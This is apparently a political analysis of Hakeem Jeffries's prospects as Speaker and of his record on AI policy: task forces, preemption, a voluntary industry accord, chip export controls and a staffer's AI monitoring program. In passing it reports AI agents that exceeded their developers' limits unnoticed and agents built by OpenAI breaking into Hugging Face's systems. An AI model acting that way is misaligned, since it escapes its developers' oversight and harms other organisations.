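### The vote on January 3, 2027

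The number of seats Democrats won is a better guide to the House vote than the 251 votes, which include those of delegates, who represent places such as Washington, D.C., and cannot vote for Speaker. Democrats had won 260 seats by December 4, with two races undecided, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). The undecided races are Louisiana run-offs on December 12. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) listed them along with a Minnesota race that a Democrat has since won.

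Jeffries needs 218 votes if all 435 members vote for a candidate. If Republicans win both run-offs, there will be 260 Democrats, and he can lose 42 of them to other candidates and still win without any Republican votes. Losing the 11 opponents and Haynes would leave him with 248 votes, 30 more than he needs. If Democrats win both run-offs, he can lose 44.

Votes of "present" would hurt him less, because they do not count toward the total. If 84 Democrats voted "present," the other 176 would still outvote 175 Republicans. Jeffries would lose only if 85 or more did so.

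In the House vote, each member must announce a choice aloud on television, and many have received a flood of calls and emails from constituents who oppose Jeffries. That could lead to some defections that did not occur in the secret ballot. But he would lose only if at least 31 more Democrats joined the 11 opponents and Haynes in voting for someone else, and there is no sign that that many will.

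His majority would also protect him after the election. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown, told Lee that small groups can have great influence when a majority is narrow. Eight Republicans were enough to remove McCarthy. With Republicans holding 175 seats and every member voting, removing Jeffries would take every Republican and 43 Democrats.

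## What has he done about artificial intelligence?

Jeffries has done almost all of his work on AI as minority leader. In that post he could organize his party around the subject and appoint members to study it, but he could not schedule a vote on an AI bill.

### The AI Task Force

In February 2024 Jeffries and Speaker Mike Johnson set up the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Each leader appointed twelve members from the House committees that deal with AI, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, co-chaired it. Jeffries's other appointees included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Don Beyer of Virginia.

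The even split gave Democrats more weight than they had on most House committees, where the majority party holds more seats. But the AI Task Force could only study the issue and make recommendations.

Its December 2024 report made 66 findings and 85 recommendations in 15 areas, from farming to national security, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The members wanted Congress to move in small steps and rely on the agencies that already regulate each industry, rather than pass a single law covering all AI. Health regulators would deal with medical AI, for example, and financial regulators with AI in lending.

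Most of the recommendations were mild. The members said that federal agencies should tell people when they use AI, and that a human should be able to fix errors when AI plays a part in highly consequential decisions. They wanted Congress to clarify intellectual property law and look for ways to counter deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. They saw little evidence for restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify, but wanted Congress to keep watching the risks.

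They took no side on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They found benefits and drawbacks to it, and recommended that Congress study the AI rules that already applied in each sector.

Jeffries called the report "serious, sober and substantive" and hoped it would lead to legislation. Its caution probably helped 24 members from both parties agree on it, but also meant it contained few specific commitments that Jeffries could later hold Republicans to.

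### The AI Commission

The AI Task Force belonged to the Congress that ended in January 2025. On December 9, 2025, Jeffries launched an all-Democratic replacement, the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, or AI Commission. Because it was a party group, he could create it without Republican consent, but it had no official powers and could not subpoena witnesses or send bills to the floor.

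Jeffries named Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the science and energy committees, joined them because of those posts. The commission was to meet throughout 2026 and build the party's expertise with help from technology companies, other interested groups and House committees, according to the Office of Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025).

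In his launch statement, Jeffries praised the "brilliance and ingenuity" of American technology companies and said it was important that they continue to thrive. The danger he named was misuse of AI by "bad actors." He also accused Republicans of having "abandoned" the AI Task Force. The task force had not continued into the new Congress, so the criticism is fair in that respect, but it is less fair to Obernolte, who kept looking for Democratic partners and found one in 2026.

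The choice of co-chairs drew an attack from the left within a month. In a letter to Jeffries dated January 8, the Revolving Door Project (2026), which campaigns against corporate influence in government, and 11 other advocacy groups objected to the leaders' ties to large technology companies. Their complaints were specific:

- Lofgren had sided with Google against an AI safety bill in California, had received technology industry donations throughout her career and had financial interests in large technology firms.
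- Lieu had warned against regulating AI quickly.
- Gottheimer, a former Microsoft employee, reportedly owned millions of dollars of the company's stock. He had also co-sponsored a bill to loosen rules on banks' use of AI, which more than 60 advocacy groups viewed with alarm.
- Foushee had reportedly helped write an industry-friendly "Innovation Agenda" for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats.

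The groups asked Jeffries to appoint members with stronger records on protecting consumers and workers. They also argued that his choices would make it harder for Democrats to campaign on regulating AI.

Lieu and Foushee replied in Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Lieu said the commission aimed to get a federal AI standard through Congress. Foushee said it would work to ensure that "every American shares in the benefits of AI," and pointed to her record on civil rights and antitrust. Neither reply addressed the donations or the stock. Jeffries kept all three co-chairs, who were still signing statements together in June.

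The dispute reflected a wider split in the party. Some Democrats wanted to campaign against technology billionaires and data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI depends on. Others feared losing the party's remaining support in Silicon Valley, or looking hostile to a useful technology. The commission's leaders were mostly in the second group.

### Preemption and the Obernolte–Trahan draft

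Republicans tried twice in 2025 to block states from regulating AI. They first put the measure in their main tax and spending bill, but had to drop it that summer. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and Senator Ted Cruz then tried to add it to the annual defense bill, but Democrats would not support it and some prominent Republicans criticized it, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026). President Trump then ordered the creation of a team to challenge state AI laws and told officials to draft a federal framework that could replace them.

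Some Democrats were open to preemption. Pallone opposed "blanket moratoriums" on state laws when the AI Commission began its work, but the advocacy groups' letter quoted Gottheimer as saying that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs." Lieu suggested that the industry should want a national standard, asking whether companies preferred rules "from 17 states" or from Congress. Jeffries did not mention state laws in his launch statement, so it does not show whether he would accept preemption or which exceptions he would insist on.

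In 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a discussion draft of an AI bill, meant to invite comment before any formal introduction. Obernolte had argued in January that Congress should define which parts of AI regulation belonged to the federal government and which to the states.

On June 4 the three co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft. They wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. They did not identify the provisions they disliked or offer their own text.

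The statement carried weight because Jeffries had chosen its signers to lead the party's work on AI, but it did not come from Jeffries himself. It also complicates both sides' accusations, because co-chairs whom critics considered too close to the industry had rejected a bipartisan bill as inadequate. A Republican whose party was accused of abandoning cooperation had helped write that bill.

### The call to slow down

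Jeffries's language changed sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had written on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 13, Jeffries called for "decisive action" to "slow down the pace of development" and make sure AI was proceeding safely, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). He noted that AI companies' chief executives had recently acknowledged the need to slow down, and said AI would be a "high priority" at a caucus meeting that Tuesday.

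Nine months earlier he had talked about companies thriving and bad actors misusing their products, but now he wanted the companies themselves to slow down. Later that month he cited AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had exceeded the limits their developers set without anyone noticing.

Benson (2026), in *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI*, complained that Jeffries had named no bill or regulatory step, only a caucus discussion. The article is hostile to Jeffries, but the complaint is accurate about the interview. Jeffries did not say whether "slow down" meant a legal limit on training new models, a licensing system or mandatory safety tests, which would have very different effects.

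Other Democrats were more specific. Trahan said that week that legislative proposals, including her own FRONTIER Act, were ready and that Congress only needed the will to move them. She, Beyer, Lieu and Sara Jacobs of California wrote to both Johnson and Jeffries, and each said that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, sent Johnson a letter on September 16 asking him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Lieu and Trahan led the letter with Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides, both of California.

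Johnson indicated the same day that the recess would go ahead. Jeffries, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, the top three House Democrats, pressed the case at a public event on September 17 as members left town. Jeffries described a recent incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The leaders could do little more than draw attention to the issue. Jeffries had not named a particular bill, which mattered partly because a discharge petition, like the one he had used on health care, requires one.

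### Trump's voluntary accord

On September 29 Trump announced an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check whether the controls worked, and create a board committee to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding."

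Jeffries told reporters that a voluntary agreement was "entirely unenforceable" and let the industry police itself. He accused Republicans of wanting no regulation at all, which he called "the height of irresponsibility." Prior (2026), in *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety*, reported that he wanted Congress to act before the end of the session. Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, also pressed the administration to disclose how it planned to respond to AI threats.

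He was right about enforcement. Under the accord, a company that broke a "morally binding" promise would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The companies were also already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

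The accord still had some value, because outside audits could reveal problems that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Its text also included the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. A bill requiring the audits would have been an obvious response, and the signers would have found it awkward to oppose.

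### Chip exports to China

Jeffries was much more specific about computer chips. On November 9, with the election won, he said he "strongly supports" putting limits on chip sales to China in the final version of the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill nearly every year, which makes it a useful way to pass other measures. It usually passes with votes from both parties, which gives the minority some bargaining power.

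The Straits Times' *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia* (2026) described three provisions in the Senate version:

- Congress would gain more authority over sales of AI chips to China.
- The United States would press its allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- Companies would have to track their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.

Jeffries asked for a full intelligence briefing in response to a controversy at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. News reports had alleged that a foreign intelligence operation targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the company had opened an internal investigation.

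Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23 after what its board called input from senior levels of the US government. Jeffries responded by demanding "ironclad export control legislation" in the defense bill and appealing to "traditional Republicans" for support, according to Parks (2026), *Jeffries wants NDAA to include 'ironclad export control' with Jensen Huang back*. He had made a similar appeal, unsuccessfully, after the House removed Kevin McCarthy as Speaker in 2023.

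After Thanksgiving, Jeffries again pledged that Democrats would block sales of advanced chips to China. His prospects were better this time because several Republicans, including three House committee chairs, had publicly raised national security questions about Nvidia. The World Socialist Web Site's *Invoking "national security," Hakeem Jeffries pledges Democrats will block sales* (2026) objected that he was attacking Republicans from the right.

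In January, Jeffries made Ro Khanna, whose California district includes technology companies, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee. One advocate told Axios that the choice "could be a big win for Nvidia." Khanna's spokesperson replied that technology leaders in the district had criticized him. Jeffries himself, however, spent November pushing for rules that would reduce Nvidia's sales.

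### Technology donors and Caucus Pulse

In its coverage of Jeffries's warnings about AI, the left-wing news site Truthout reported $150,000 in donations from executives at Anduril, a defense technology company, and $44,300 from an executive at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) repeated the figures. The donations are a reason to watch how Jeffries handles military and government uses of AI, where both companies do business, but they do not show that he changed a position in return. His statements that autumn became tougher on the industry.

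The Truthout article was mainly about Caucus Pulse, an AI program built by a member of Jeffries's staff. The Washington Sun had revealed the program on November 19, the day after the caucus nominated Jeffries for Speaker, after finding its code in a public online repository. The staffer made it largely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and paid X for posts from hundreds of accounts, most of them belonging to House members and journalists. The program processed 114,647 posts in about six weeks.

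Caucus Pulse tracked the caucus's factions, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries and recorded which members defended him. It also drafted one-line attacks on Republicans for him to use. In a September memo about Coxon's warning, it recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill," and suggested that Jeffries not echo Coxon's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats.

Jeffries's office answered that he had not known about the program and had never used its material. His spokesperson, Christie Stephenson, called it "a short-lived experiment" that a staffer had run "in a personal capacity" without official resources, and said the office was handling the matter internally. The office added that House rules allow staff to use AI to collect public information. It had spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools since January 2025.

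That account is plausible, but the program's purpose was clearly work for Jeffries, even if the staffer built it privately. *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* (Walker, 2026) reported that the program's instructions described its user as a research analyst in the leader's "research and writing shop." The memo is weak evidence of influence. Jeffries did avoid naming a bill, as it advised, but he also called on national television for slower development, which was much closer to Coxon's view than the memo recommended.

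Critics called it hypocritical to use AI while campaigning to regulate it. Several experts told Mesa they saw no real conflict as long as offices are open about what they use, and political staff have always collected press clippings. The better objection is about openness, because members learned from a newspaper that, in the months before they voted on his nomination, someone in their leader's office had been recording who defended him.

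### AI in his plans for 2027

Jeffries's firmest commitment on AI for 2027 is the "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" inquiry he promised in his statement on Huang's reinstatement. It would investigate "business malfeasance" at Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists it among many technology inquiries that Democrats have said they will pursue once they control the committees and can issue subpoenas. Jeffries described the wrongdoing as fact before the inquiry had begun, which will make it easier for Nvidia and the administration to call the result partisan.

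His plans for legislation are less clear. When ABC asked in September whether he would be Speaker if Democrats won, he turned to what they would do with a majority: lower the cost of living, make health care affordable and fight corruption. He left out AI, although he had called it a high priority in the same interview. In November it was still unclear whether he would create a special House committee on AI policy.

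Voters gave Jeffries a reason to make AI a higher priority. In an NBC News election survey that Mesa cited, nearly a quarter of voters said AI and data centers were crucial to their choice for Congress, and another third called them a major factor. Those voters favored Democrats by 64 percent to 34 percent.

As Speaker, Jeffries could bring an AI safety bill to the floor whenever his caucus agreed on one. Trump, who said in September that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth, could veto it, but House committees can issue subpoenas and hold hearings without his approval.
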